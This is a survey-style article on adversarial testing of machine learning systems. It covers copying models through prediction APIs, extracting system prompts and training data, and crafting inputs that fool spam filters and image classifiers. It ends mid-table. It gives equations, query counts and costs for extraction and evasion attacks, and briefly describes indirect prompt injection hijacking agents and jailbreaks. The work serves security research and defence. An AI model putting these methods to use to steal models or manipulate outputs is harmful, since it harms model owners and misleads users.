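# Adversarial testing of AI systems for model extraction and output manipulation

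## What an AI system's outputs can give away

Model extraction means using an AI model's outputs to recover its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or to reproduce its behaviour. Output manipulation means making an AI system return, or its user receive, an output that an attacker has chosen or corrupted. An attacker can attempt either one without breaking into a computer. Companies commonly run their models on their own servers and give customers access through an application programming interface (API), a channel for one program to send requests to another. Every reply carries some information about the model that produced it.

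Researchers study these attacks mostly by carrying them out. By 2004 they had shown that altered inputs could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2016 they copied models from commercial prediction services, and by 2026 they were also testing reasoning models, language models that write intermediate steps before they answer. The wider field, adversarial machine learning, also covers attacks on a model's training data, but those require access that ordinary customers usually lack.

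### One request and what comes back

Suppose a company sends an email to a hosted spam filter. The filter returns at least a label, "spam" or "not spam". One label tells an attacker very little, but a few hundred can reveal a lot about where the filter separates spam from other email, if the attacker edits a message a little at a time and watches for the label to change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard classification of such attacks, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

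Many filters also return a confidence score, say 0.93 for "spam". The score moves with small edits even when the label stays put, so the attacker can see whether an edit helped. Scores also make copying cheaper. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, notes that scores and probabilities carry more information per query than bare labels, though an attacker with more queries to spend may manage with labels alone. The same scores can expose the people in the training data: MITRE's *Invert AI Model* describes attackers who use them to reconstruct private training records. (MITRE is a US non-profit organisation that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems.)

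Each reply from a language model is a ready-made training example for anyone who wants another model to write the same way. Replies may also reveal things the owner meant to keep private, such as memorised training data or the system prompt, the instructions that an application's designer places before the user's message. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some pairings of model and dataset.

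Some services return token probabilities along with the text. A token is a word or word fragment, and its probability is the one the model assigned to it coming next. OpenAI's API reference lists the logarithms of these probabilities as an optional field. The probabilities are the language model's counterpart to the spam filter's score, but they reveal more because the model calculates them from logits, the raw scores its last layer produces. Researchers have used outputs of this kind to recover part of that layer from commercial models.

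Reasoning models produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the visible answer, which the customer receives only in part. The full trace would make excellent training material for a competitor. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the reasoning text it returns is always a summary, which developers can switch off. An earlier version, *Extended thinking*, gave "preventing misuse" as a reason for summarising. A summary still discloses the outline of an approach. The customer also receives a data block containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software sends back unchanged on the next turn so that the model can continue its reasoning. An attacker without the key cannot read the block, but has a copy of it and can see how long it is.

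An attacker can often get the length of the reasoning more directly, from the token counts returned with a response. A sample response in OpenAI's documentation lists 438 output tokens, 64 of them reasoning tokens. Customers need these counts to check their bills, but an attacker can use them to sort questions by how much hidden reasoning each one took.

Error messages reveal smaller details. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted an error that identified the setting that caused it and explained that the service does not supply encrypted content for stored responses. Such details help honest programmers, but someone who patiently collects error messages could also use them to work out how parts of the service behave.

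The last source of information is response time, which no provider can withhold entirely. Security engineers call it a side channel, a way to infer a secret from how a program runs rather than from what it returns. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who recovered simple neural networks from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions, but that takes equipment close to the machine. An attacker can measure the timing of every reply, although network delays and busy servers make the measurements noisy.

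### Victim, surrogate, threat model and budget

The victim model is the model under attack, which the attacker can query but not inspect. The surrogate is the model the attacker trains or calculates from the victim's outputs. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) describes the attacker as adjusting the surrogate to reduce a loss ℓ(f′(x), M(x)), where f′(x) is the surrogate's output for an input x and M(x) is the victim's. The loss grows as the two outputs diverge. It doesn't include the correct answer to x, so a surrogate trained this way learns the victim's mistakes too. Testers therefore distinguish capability (how well the surrogate does against correct answers) from fidelity (how closely it matches the victim, right or wrong).

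A threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box when the attacker has little beyond the ability to send queries, and gray-box in between. People often describe access in too little detail. Two customers of the same language model may both have "query access", even though one receives token probabilities and can adjust the randomness of the output while the other sees only finished text.

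The query budget is the number of requests, tokens or dollars an attack may use. A result in this field means little without it. The experiments in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* allowed the attacker 500 queries and measured fidelity with R², a statistic that approaches 1 as the surrogate's numerical outputs approach the victim's. A low R² there could mean that the victim was hard to copy, that 500 queries were too few, that the attacker chose the wrong kind of surrogate or sampled the wrong inputs, or that the outputs revealed too little. A fair comparison of attacks requires a fixed budget, which *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) uses for six attacks.

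How much an attacker learns on a given budget also depends on how he chooses his inputs. He might draw them at random, or he might pick each new one where his current surrogate model is least certain. A test that uses only random inputs may understate what a more careful attacker could do with the same budget.

### What attackers want

An attacker may copy a model just to stop paying for it. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* describes the harm as the thief's unlimited use of a service that the owner sells by the query.

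Other attackers want information the model holds. This might be a passage of training text, a customer's document the model is working on, or the hidden reasoning behind an answer. Even a single fact can be revealing. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that person's diagnosis.

Attackers who want to manipulate outputs look for inputs that produce the answer they prefer, such as a malicious email that an email filter classifies as safe. The attacker need not be the user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document, and a language model follows them when it reads that text for a user, who then receives an output the third party chose.

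It helps to test for these goals separately, since success at one does not imply success at another. A surrogate may match its victim's answers closely and still reveal nothing about any particular training record. But an attacker can pursue the goals in sequence, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step toward other attacks. With a copy on his own machine, the attacker can try as many inputs as he likes unobserved. He can also calculate exactly how each change to an input shifts the output, which a black-box attacker has to estimate. He then sends only the finished input to the victim. This works when the two models make the same mistakes, as separately trained models do surprisingly often, a property researchers call transferability.

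The clearest example is an email filter sold by Proofpoint, a security company. The filter wrote spam scores into the headers of the emails it processed, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. When a message went to an address that did not exist, another mail server could bounce it back with the scores attached. Researchers collected scores, trained a copycat classifier on them, and used what they learned from the copy to write emails that scored better with the real filter.

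Vassilev and colleagues write that the researchers evaded Proofpoint's protection but that no attack in the wild resulted. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity at 3.7, or "low". It says that the copied score was an intermediate value which the product did not use directly to block spam, that the company updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also run a newer engine which adjusts to each recipient. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and whether a better score would get a malicious email into someone's inbox remains in dispute. Proofpoint does not deny that the scores were enough to build a useful copy, and it told customers they could remove the scores from the headers with no loss of effectiveness.

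### Simulated attacks, benchmarks and incidents

The researchers carried out a simulated attack on Proofpoint's filter. In this kind of test, testers act as an attacker under a stated threat model and record what they obtained and the resources they used. "Red teaming" is a broader name for structured testing of this sort. Some tests target live products, but testers often prefer a model they run themselves, because they can then compare a recovered parameter or training record with the original.

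An ordinary benchmark uses a set of questions fixed in advance, and its score is usually an average over all of them. An attacker instead chooses each query based on the last reply, and may need only one input that gets through. Some benchmarks do include attacks, packaged as a repeatable set. AgentDojo, for instance, measures how often instructions hidden in the data that outside tools return can hijack an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to take actions). Such a set makes systems easier to compare, but its attacks do not adapt to defences built later.

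After a real incident, investigators have to reconstruct the attacker's goal, budget and methods, if they can. Incidents are still useful because they show what attackers choose to do in practice. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. The study identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. In those 100, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had used none of the sophisticated optimisation found in the research literature. A laboratory test can therefore use far more sophisticated attacks than real attackers do and still miss the ones they use.

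A successful simulated attack proves that a weakness exists, at least in that version of the system and under those conditions, but a failed one proves only that one method failed with one budget on one occasion. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find, and that the results can change as new attacks appear. One study supports this warning. Its researchers got past 13 published defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence being tested.

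Cryptographers can sometimes avoid this problem by proving that a scheme is secure under stated assumptions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. Failed attacks are still some evidence of security, since a system that has withstood many competent attempts is probably harder to break than one that fell to the first. Any claim based on this evidence should specify the resources an attacker is assumed to have.

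### Where NIST and MITRE place the three goals

NIST classifies attacks by the property of the system that the attacker violates. Copying a model and recovering its data both count as "privacy compromise" because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, the field uses "privacy" where traditional cybersecurity would say "confidentiality". Manipulating outputs counts as "integrity violation". MITRE's ATLAS is instead organised around what attackers do.

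| Attacker's goal | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | MITRE ATLAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the model | Privacy compromise: model extraction (NISTAML.031) | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) |
| Recover information it holds | Privacy compromise: reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034), prompt extraction (.035), data extraction (.038) | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001); Infer Training Data Membership |
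| Manipulate its outputs | Integrity violation: evasion (.022), black-box evasion (.025), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), misaligned outputs (.027) | Craft Adversarial Data; Evade AI Model |

In June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on the first page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues' report, but the identifiers in the table also appear in the report's body.

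The NIST and MITRE schemes are broadly similar but define model extraction differently. NIST's glossary defines it as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* defines it as obtaining a functional copy, meaning a separate model that mimics the original's behaviour. An attacker could do either without the other. He might recover one layer of a language model exactly and still have nothing he can run, or he might train a good imitation whose parameters look nothing like the original's. A claim that somebody "extracted" a model is therefore ambiguous unless the definition is given.

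MITRE's ATLAS also groups model copying with data recovery, under *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*. It lists *AI Model Inference API Access* separately because the same access can help an attacker learn about a model, prepare an attack or deliver one. NIST also has two categories that match none of the three goals. "Availability breakdown" covers attacks that stop other people from using a system. "Misuse enablement" covers jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's restrictions to obtain help its owner has forbidden.

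### Distillation with and without permission

In MITRE's description of extraction, an attacker repeatedly queries a model, collects its outputs, and uses them as labels to train a separate model. This is the same technique as distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which is a normal and lawful part of AI development. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and some developers release models under licences that let others distil them. Researchers have also proposed a form of distillation as a defence against manipulated inputs, though a later attack defeated it.

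The same distillation technique can be authorised or unauthorised, depending on who owns the victim model and what the licence or terms of service allow. Many providers let customers use outputs freely for most purposes but forbid using them to train competing models. Whether breaching such terms is also illegal may vary by country.

Technical evidence can settle only part of an accusation. A close match between two models may suggest that one learned from the other's outputs, but it cannot show whether the owner agreed or whether the outputs came from a public dataset compiled by someone else. The manner of access does not settle the matter either, since MITRE notes that attackers may use legitimate API access. A provider that suspects a copying campaign like those AI companies reported in 2026 has to find out who sent the queries and on what terms.

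## Copying classifiers through prediction services, 2016 to 2020

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, were selling machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded data, the provider trained a model on it, and the customer sent the model new inputs and got predictions back. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other people for each query. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) worked out how many queries a user would need to copy such a model and stop paying, and found an average of 41 for the simplest kind of model.

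### Solving for a model's parameters

That simplest kind is logistic regression, a common way to sort things into two classes. The model multiplies each of an input's d features (the numbers that describe it) by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, the intercept, and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. An attacker who receives p can undo the conversion:

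log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and can calculate the left-hand side, so each reply gives him a linear equation in which only the d weights and the intercept are unknown. With d + 1 queries he has as many equations as unknowns and can solve them exactly, provided none of the equations follows from the others. He can choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. The number of queries needed does not depend on the size of the training set.

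Take a model with two features, w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. Three queries are enough.

| Query | Probability | log(p / (1 − p)) | Probability rounded to one decimal | log(p / (1 − p)) after rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

At (0, 0) the weights drop out, which leaves b = 0.5. The query (1, 0) gives the first weight plus b, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Likewise, (0, 1) gives the second weight plus b, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

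If the service rounds its probabilities to one decimal place, the same steps give roughly w = (1.79, −0.81) and b = 0.41, so every parameter is off by between 10% and 20%. The copy is still good because each model changes its label where w·x + b = 0, and the two boundaries lie close together. If both features range from 0 to 1, the models give different labels on about 0.6% of possible inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested rounding the confidence scores of models with more than two classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. BigML already rounded to five, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

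### What the tests on Amazon and BigML measured

Tramèr and colleagues first attacked models running on their own machines. They copied logistic regressions for every two-class dataset they tried, with at most 113 queries, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. They then attacked the live services.

| Service and model | Dataset | Queries | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
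| Amazon, logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched their victims on 100% of tested inputs. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the Adult copy cost 15 cents.

The Amazon counts are higher than 41 for two reasons. The Digits model has ten classes and 64 features, so it has 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. For the Adult model, Amazon sorted numerical features into bins, so the researchers first had to find the edges of the bins, and they included those searches in the count.

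BigML's decision trees needed a different attack because a tree looks up its confidence score instead of calculating it from a smooth formula. It puts the input through a series of tests, such as whether a loan is above a certain size, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label and a score. The scores were precise enough that they often identified the leaf, so the researchers could find the thresholds on the path by changing one feature at a time and watching for a new score. BigML also answered queries with features missing, which let the researchers map a tree from the top down. For a tree trained on tax data, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

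The researchers attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts. This was the proper way to run the test, but it means that nobody copied a stranger's model. The researchers also knew or could guess what type of model they were attacking. The models were small, and the largest neural network they copied by solving equations had 2,225 parameters.

The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label and hide the scores, which forces an attacker to make more queries. For two-class linear models, an attacker who chose queries adaptively then needed 827 on average to reach 99% agreement with the original. For linear models with more classes, the average was 26,000, about a hundred times as many as the equation-solving attack needed. Neural networks took 108,200 queries per model to reach 99.16% agreement on test data, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker would save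 any money by making that many queries.

### Knockoff Nets

Attackers who solve equations for a model's parameters need to know the form of those equations. They usually don't know it for a large image classifier, which may also have millions of parameters. They can instead train a surrogate model on the classifier's outputs.

Orekondy and colleagues copied image classifiers in 2019 with an attack called Knockoff Nets. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture or training data, what the service is for, or what its classes mean. He sends the victim photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and records the full list of probabilities it returns for each. He then trains a publicly available image model to give the same probabilities.

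The photographs can be unrelated to what the victim was built to recognise. The original victims classified images of subjects such as birds, indoor scenes and diabetic eye disease. A photograph of a teapot fits none of those classes, but the probabilities a victim assigns to it still give some information about how that victim separates its classes.

According to the 2021 survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network*, other researchers re-tested Knockoff Nets on five complex victim models and confirmed that it worked. The surrogate could have a different architecture from the victim, as long as both had started from pretrained models. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), the attack needs thousands of queries, while later attacks that generate their own inputs instead of using public images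 need millions.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses two standard attacks, Knockoff Nets and a descendant of the 2016 work that trains a surrogate on returned probabilities. But its experiments set aside 20% of each dataset for building the surrogate, so the attacker works with data much like the victim's own. The attacker in the 2019 Knockoff Nets threat model had no such data, so a result from one setting shouldn't be read as a result for the other.

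### Copying BERT with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, extended the idea to text. BERT is a language model that Google had released publicly, and developers commonly fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. The researchers built the victim models themselves by fine-tuning BERT on four tasks, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the public BERT on the victims' answers.

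The attacker had none of the victims' training data. The queries were either real text from Wikipedia or words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary, with a little structure added. For question answering, for example, the attacker built "questions" from words in the passage. The results below use as many queries as the victim had training examples. Accuracy and agreement were both measured on real examples of each task, and "agreement" is how often the surrogate and victim gave the same answer.

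| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, random words | Surrogate, Wikipedia | Agreement, Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
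| Yes/no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed to train | 66.8% | 72.5% |

F1 measures how much the words of two answers overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers estimated the costs from Google's prices for related services.

A surrogate trained only on random words came within three points of the victim model on sentiment. The yes/no result is much weaker than it looks, since a program that always gave the more common answer would score 62.1%. With fifty times as many queries, at a cost of about $516, the yes/no surrogate reached 72.7%.

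Returning only labels hardly helped the victim here. On the three tasks where the researchers tried it, the surrogate lost less than one percentage point. The 2016 results seem to conflict with this because the earlier attack used scores to solve equations, which requires precise values, whereas a surrogate can be trained on many rough ones.

The attack owed much of its success to the public BERT model. When the researchers trained a question-answering network without such pretraining, it reached 79.5 F1 with the original questions and the victim's answers, but only 58.9 with the Wikipedia queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, conclude that extraction gets easier as commercial models converge on one architecture. Krishna and colleagues concluded from their own comparisons that matching the victim's architecture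 matters less than starting from the strongest pretrained model available. The results favour their reading, since a surrogate built on XLNet, a stronger model than BERT, reached 89.2 F1 with the Wikipedia queries, against 86.1 for one built on BERT, the victim's own base.

### Capability, fidelity and functional equivalence

The BERT table gives two scores for each Wikipedia surrogate, its accuracy and its agreement with the victim. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, gave these measures the definitions that researchers still use. As before, M(x) is the victim's output and f′(x) the surrogate's; let y be the correct answer. Then:

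- Capability, which Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy, is the probability that f′(x) = y, for examples (x, y) drawn from the task.
- Fidelity is the probability that f′(x) = M(x), for inputs x drawn from a distribution the tester chooses.
- Functional equivalence means that f′(x) = M(x) for every possible x.

Testers estimate capability and fidelity by counting matches on a sample, usually between top labels. Functional equivalence covers the whole output, including any probabilities.

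Suppose a spam filter and three surrogates each classify ten emails, where S is spam and N is not spam.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Capability | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | S | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | N | N | | |
| Victim | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | N | N | S | 80% | |
| Surrogate A | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | N | N | S | 80% | 100% |
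| Surrogate B | S | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | N | N | 100% | 80% |
| Surrogate C | N | S | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | N | 80% | 60% |

Surrogate A repeats both of the victim's mistakes. Surrogate B makes none, so it is a better spam filter than A but a less faithful copy of the victim. Surrogate C has the same accuracy as the victim but errs on different emails. Its fidelity is 60%, the lowest possible for two models that are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice. A thief who wants a free spam filter would choose B, but someone who wants to know which spam the victim lets through needs A.

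A fidelity score needs a baseline, because any two decent models agree on easy cases. Krishna and colleagues produced a useful one for another purpose when they trained five question-answering victim models on the same data, changing only the random seed. On ordinary questions, the five agreed with one another at 90.4 F1, while the surrogate trained on Wikipedia queries agreed with its victim at 86.6. By this measure, the surrogate resembled its victim less than a retrained victim would have.

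### Why fidelity depends on the inputs

The tester chooses the inputs used to calculate fidelity, and that choice can change the score a great deal. For example, the rounded copy of the two-feature model disagrees with the original on 0.6% of inputs when the features range from 0 to 1, and on 1.5% when they range from −1 to 1. It would disagree far more often on inputs near the boundary.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely a surrogate could match its victim on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the victim's training data and settings and trained the surrogate repeatedly. The two models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to cause errors, and 60.2% of random noise inputs. Fixing the random seeds as well raised agreement on ordinary pictures only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors introduced small variations.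 Training constrains a model's behaviour less on inputs unlike its training data, so separate training runs differ more on those inputs.

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum fidelity that the replicated model reached in this study. Trained surrogates can score higher on other tasks, and Jagielski and colleagues themselves trained one with 97.6% fidelity on photographs of house numbers. The Fashion-MNIST victim was only about 90% accurate, which left many doubtful cases on which the surrogate and the victim could disagree.

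Random inputs are sometimes the easier test. One of the copied BigML trees, a spam classifier, matched the original on 100% of random inputs but only 87.2% of real test emails. Presumably the random inputs seldom reached the branches that the copy lacked. A tester who reported only the random sample would have called this copy perfect, so it is safer to report both results and say which matters for the attacker's goal.

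### Recovering a neural network exactly

Testing two models on a finite sample of inputs cannot establish that they are functionally equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even given both sets of weights, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. A claim of equivalence therefore has to be justified by how the attack works.

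The researchers built such an attack for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. As the attacker moves the network's input along a straight line, the output therefore traces straight segments joined at kinks, and at each kink one unit switches on or off. The change in slope at a kink reveals the unit's weights, up to their scale and sign. Further queries settle the sign. The attacker can't recover the original scale from outputs alone and doesn't need it, because doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Once the attacker has the hidden layer, they can find the remaining weights by solving a system of linear equations, much as in 2016.

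For a network with 12,500 parameters, the attack took about 150,000 queries and the copy agreed with the victim on every one of 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters it took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed on two images. But the service has to return logits as 64-bit numbers, and the attack fails if it perturbs its outputs or returns only labels. Deeper networks were out of reach, because small errors in the first layer grow in the next. (In 2024 researchers used a different direct attack to recover the whole last layer of some commercial language models, up to changes that leave the outputs the same.)

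### Fidelity curves and the cost of a query

Most of these results are single points, one score at one budget. The experiments of Jagielski and colleagues on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show what a single point can hide. The researchers trained one surrogate only on the images it had sent to the victim. They trained another with a technique called MixMatch, which also learns from images that nobody has labelled. These are the fidelity scores:

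| Queries | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Queried and unlabelled images | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

The surrogate with unlabelled images led its rival by under seven points at 4,000 queries but by 35 points at 250, so a tester who looked only at 4,000 queries would miss the larger gap. It also did better with 250 queries than its rival did with 4,000, at least a sixteenfold reduction in queries.

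Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, recommend that every study of a trained surrogate publish this kind of curve, plotting fidelity against the number of queries, and compare how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. Their review covers 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, the extra information some services return about why a model gave its answer. One type of explanation is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change with a small change in each feature. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals them all, whereas recovering the weights and the intercept previously took d + 1 queries. In one experiment the review describes, a small image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned labels.

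Those ten queries aren't comparable with ten ordinary ones, since each reply contained a number for every pixel. Some methods also run the model many times on altered versions of the input to explain a single prediction, so one request may cause many evaluations that the customer doesn't see. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want studies to report the number of outside requests, the size and precision of each reply, and, where measurable, the number of internal evaluations. They also ask for a baseline in which the same attacker, with the same budget and data, doesn't receive the explanation.

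The number of queries leaves out some of the attacker's resources. The CIFAR10 attacker with unlabelled images made only 250 queries, but also had the rest of the victim's 50,000 training images, without their labels. Studies differ so often in the resources they give the attacker that Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank extraction methods across papers. Researchers are still studying which of the attacker's advantages matter most, and *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) is about the factors that people overstate and understate. The count of outside requests is also useful to a provider because customers pay for these requests and a query detector can observe them.

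## From observed outputs to manipulated outputs, 2017 onwards

An attacker can use a model's outputs to manipulate it in two ways. He can train a surrogate on them and use it to prepare his inputs, as the researchers did with Proofpoint's spam filter. Or he can query the victim model directly while altering an input, keeping the changes that move the score or label toward the answer he wants. Training a surrogate requires queries up front, but he can then reuse it for any number of inputs, whereas a search usually has to start again for each one.

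An attacker can also leave the model alone and change its output on the way to the user. No test of the model would reveal this, because the change happens after the model produces its output.

### Transfer rate and attack success rate

The transfer rate is the percentage of surrogate-fooling inputs that also fool the victim. The attack success rate is the percentage of all attempts in which the victim does what the attacker wanted. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images to cause misclassifications, and the surrogate misclassifies 80 of them. The victim misclassifies 40 of those 80, plus 5 of the 20 that the surrogate got right. The transfer rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the attack success rate is 45 out of 100, or 45%.

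Both rates depend on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder, so a 90% success rate for untargeted attacks may be less impressive than a 60% rate for targeted ones.

### Attacking through a surrogate

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, published at a security conference in 2017), Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker needs only labels to do this. They first attacked a handwritten-digit classifier they had trained through their own account on MetaMind, an online service that chose the model's design and returned only labels.

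The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, got labels for them from the victim model, and trained a rough surrogate. They then altered each digit slightly, in a direction that the surrogate's output was sensitive to, and sent the altered digits to the victim model for labels. Each round doubled the training set, and six rounds brought it to 6,400 images. Querying with random noise did not work. Krishna and colleagues later copied language classifiers using random words, but their surrogates started from a pretrained model, unlike the digit surrogates.

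To make the manipulated images, the researchers used the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇c)

Here c is the surrogate's error on the image x, and ∇c is the gradient of that error, with one number for each pixel. The method changes every pixel's value by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. The attacker can calculate the gradient only for the surrogate, whose parameters he has.

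MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of 10,000 altered digits with ε at 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A second surrogate, which started from 150 digits in a public test collection, raised the figure to 84.24%. Papernot and colleagues call this figure "transferability", but it is an attack success rate in the sense used here because it covers all the altered digits, including any that failed to fool the surrogate. It also includes digits that the victim would have got wrong anyway, as it did with about 5% of ordinary digits.

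The researchers repeated the attack on digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon and Google. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, which they threw away. They tried two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and a logistic regression, and recorded how often the victims misclassified altered digits:

| Queries to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
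| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which may be why the logistic regression surrogate did so well with 800 queries. But *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which reports the same 800-query results, found that inputs altered to cause errors in one model could also cause errors in models trained by different techniques.

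A surrogate with a low capability score can still be harmful, because it doesn't have to be a good classifier to produce images that fool the target model. The two surrogates used against MetaMind classified only 67.00% and 81.20% of ordinary test digits correctly. In a separate experiment on traffic signs, images from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy fooled the target model at least as often as those from surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

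The surrogate's architecture seems to have mattered more than Papernot and colleagues say. They describe its effect as limited, but their own comparison of nine architectures gave rates from 43% to 76%, and the best result came from a copy of the victim's architecture.

Images that fool the surrogate do not always fool the victim. When the researchers trained a victim on strongly altered images, 93.55% of the attacker's images fooled the surrogate but only 1.31% fooled the victim. When they trained a victim on weaker alterations, an attack calculated directly from its parameters succeeded 10.12% of the time, while images made on a surrogate succeeded 38.54% of the time. According to the researchers, this training hid the victim's useful gradients without removing its errors, and the attacker could still follow the surrogate's gradients. A tester who tried only the direct attack would have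 greatly overestimated this victim's safety.

### Searching with scores or labels

Surrogate models are less reliable for targeted attacks. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) therefore estimated the gradient by querying the victim model instead of using a surrogate.

Suppose the attacker wants the victim to call a picture of a dog a "teapot". He adds a random pattern of faint noise to the picture, and the victim gives "teapot" a probability of 0.12. He subtracts the same pattern from the original picture and gets 0.09. The pattern points in a helpful direction, so he gives it a positive weight in proportion to the difference, 0.03. The weighted average of many such patterns is an estimate of the gradient:

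g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

P is the probability of the target class, uᵢ is the i-th random pattern, σ is the strength of the noise, and n is the number of patterns. Each pattern requires two queries. The attacker takes a small step in the estimated direction, makes sure no pixel has changed too much from the original, and repeats.

This score-based attack needs the probability of the target class. If the service returns only the top label and its probability, the attacker can't see the target's score until the target ranks first. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a picture of the target class and gradually changing it toward the picture they wanted to disguise, while keeping the target class ranked first.

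In a label-only attack, the attacker sees no probabilities, so he has to make his own score. He adds random noise to the current image many times and records how often the model still returns the target label. The more often it does, the farther the image probably is from the edge of the region that the model gives that label. The method works, but each score takes many queries.

The researchers ran all three attacks on a public image classifier, with a randomly chosen target for each image and the same limit on pixel changes. Costs in the last column are based on the $2.40 per 1,000 predictions that Clarifai, a commercial image service, charged at the time.

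| What the attacker sees | Targeted success | Median queries per image | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
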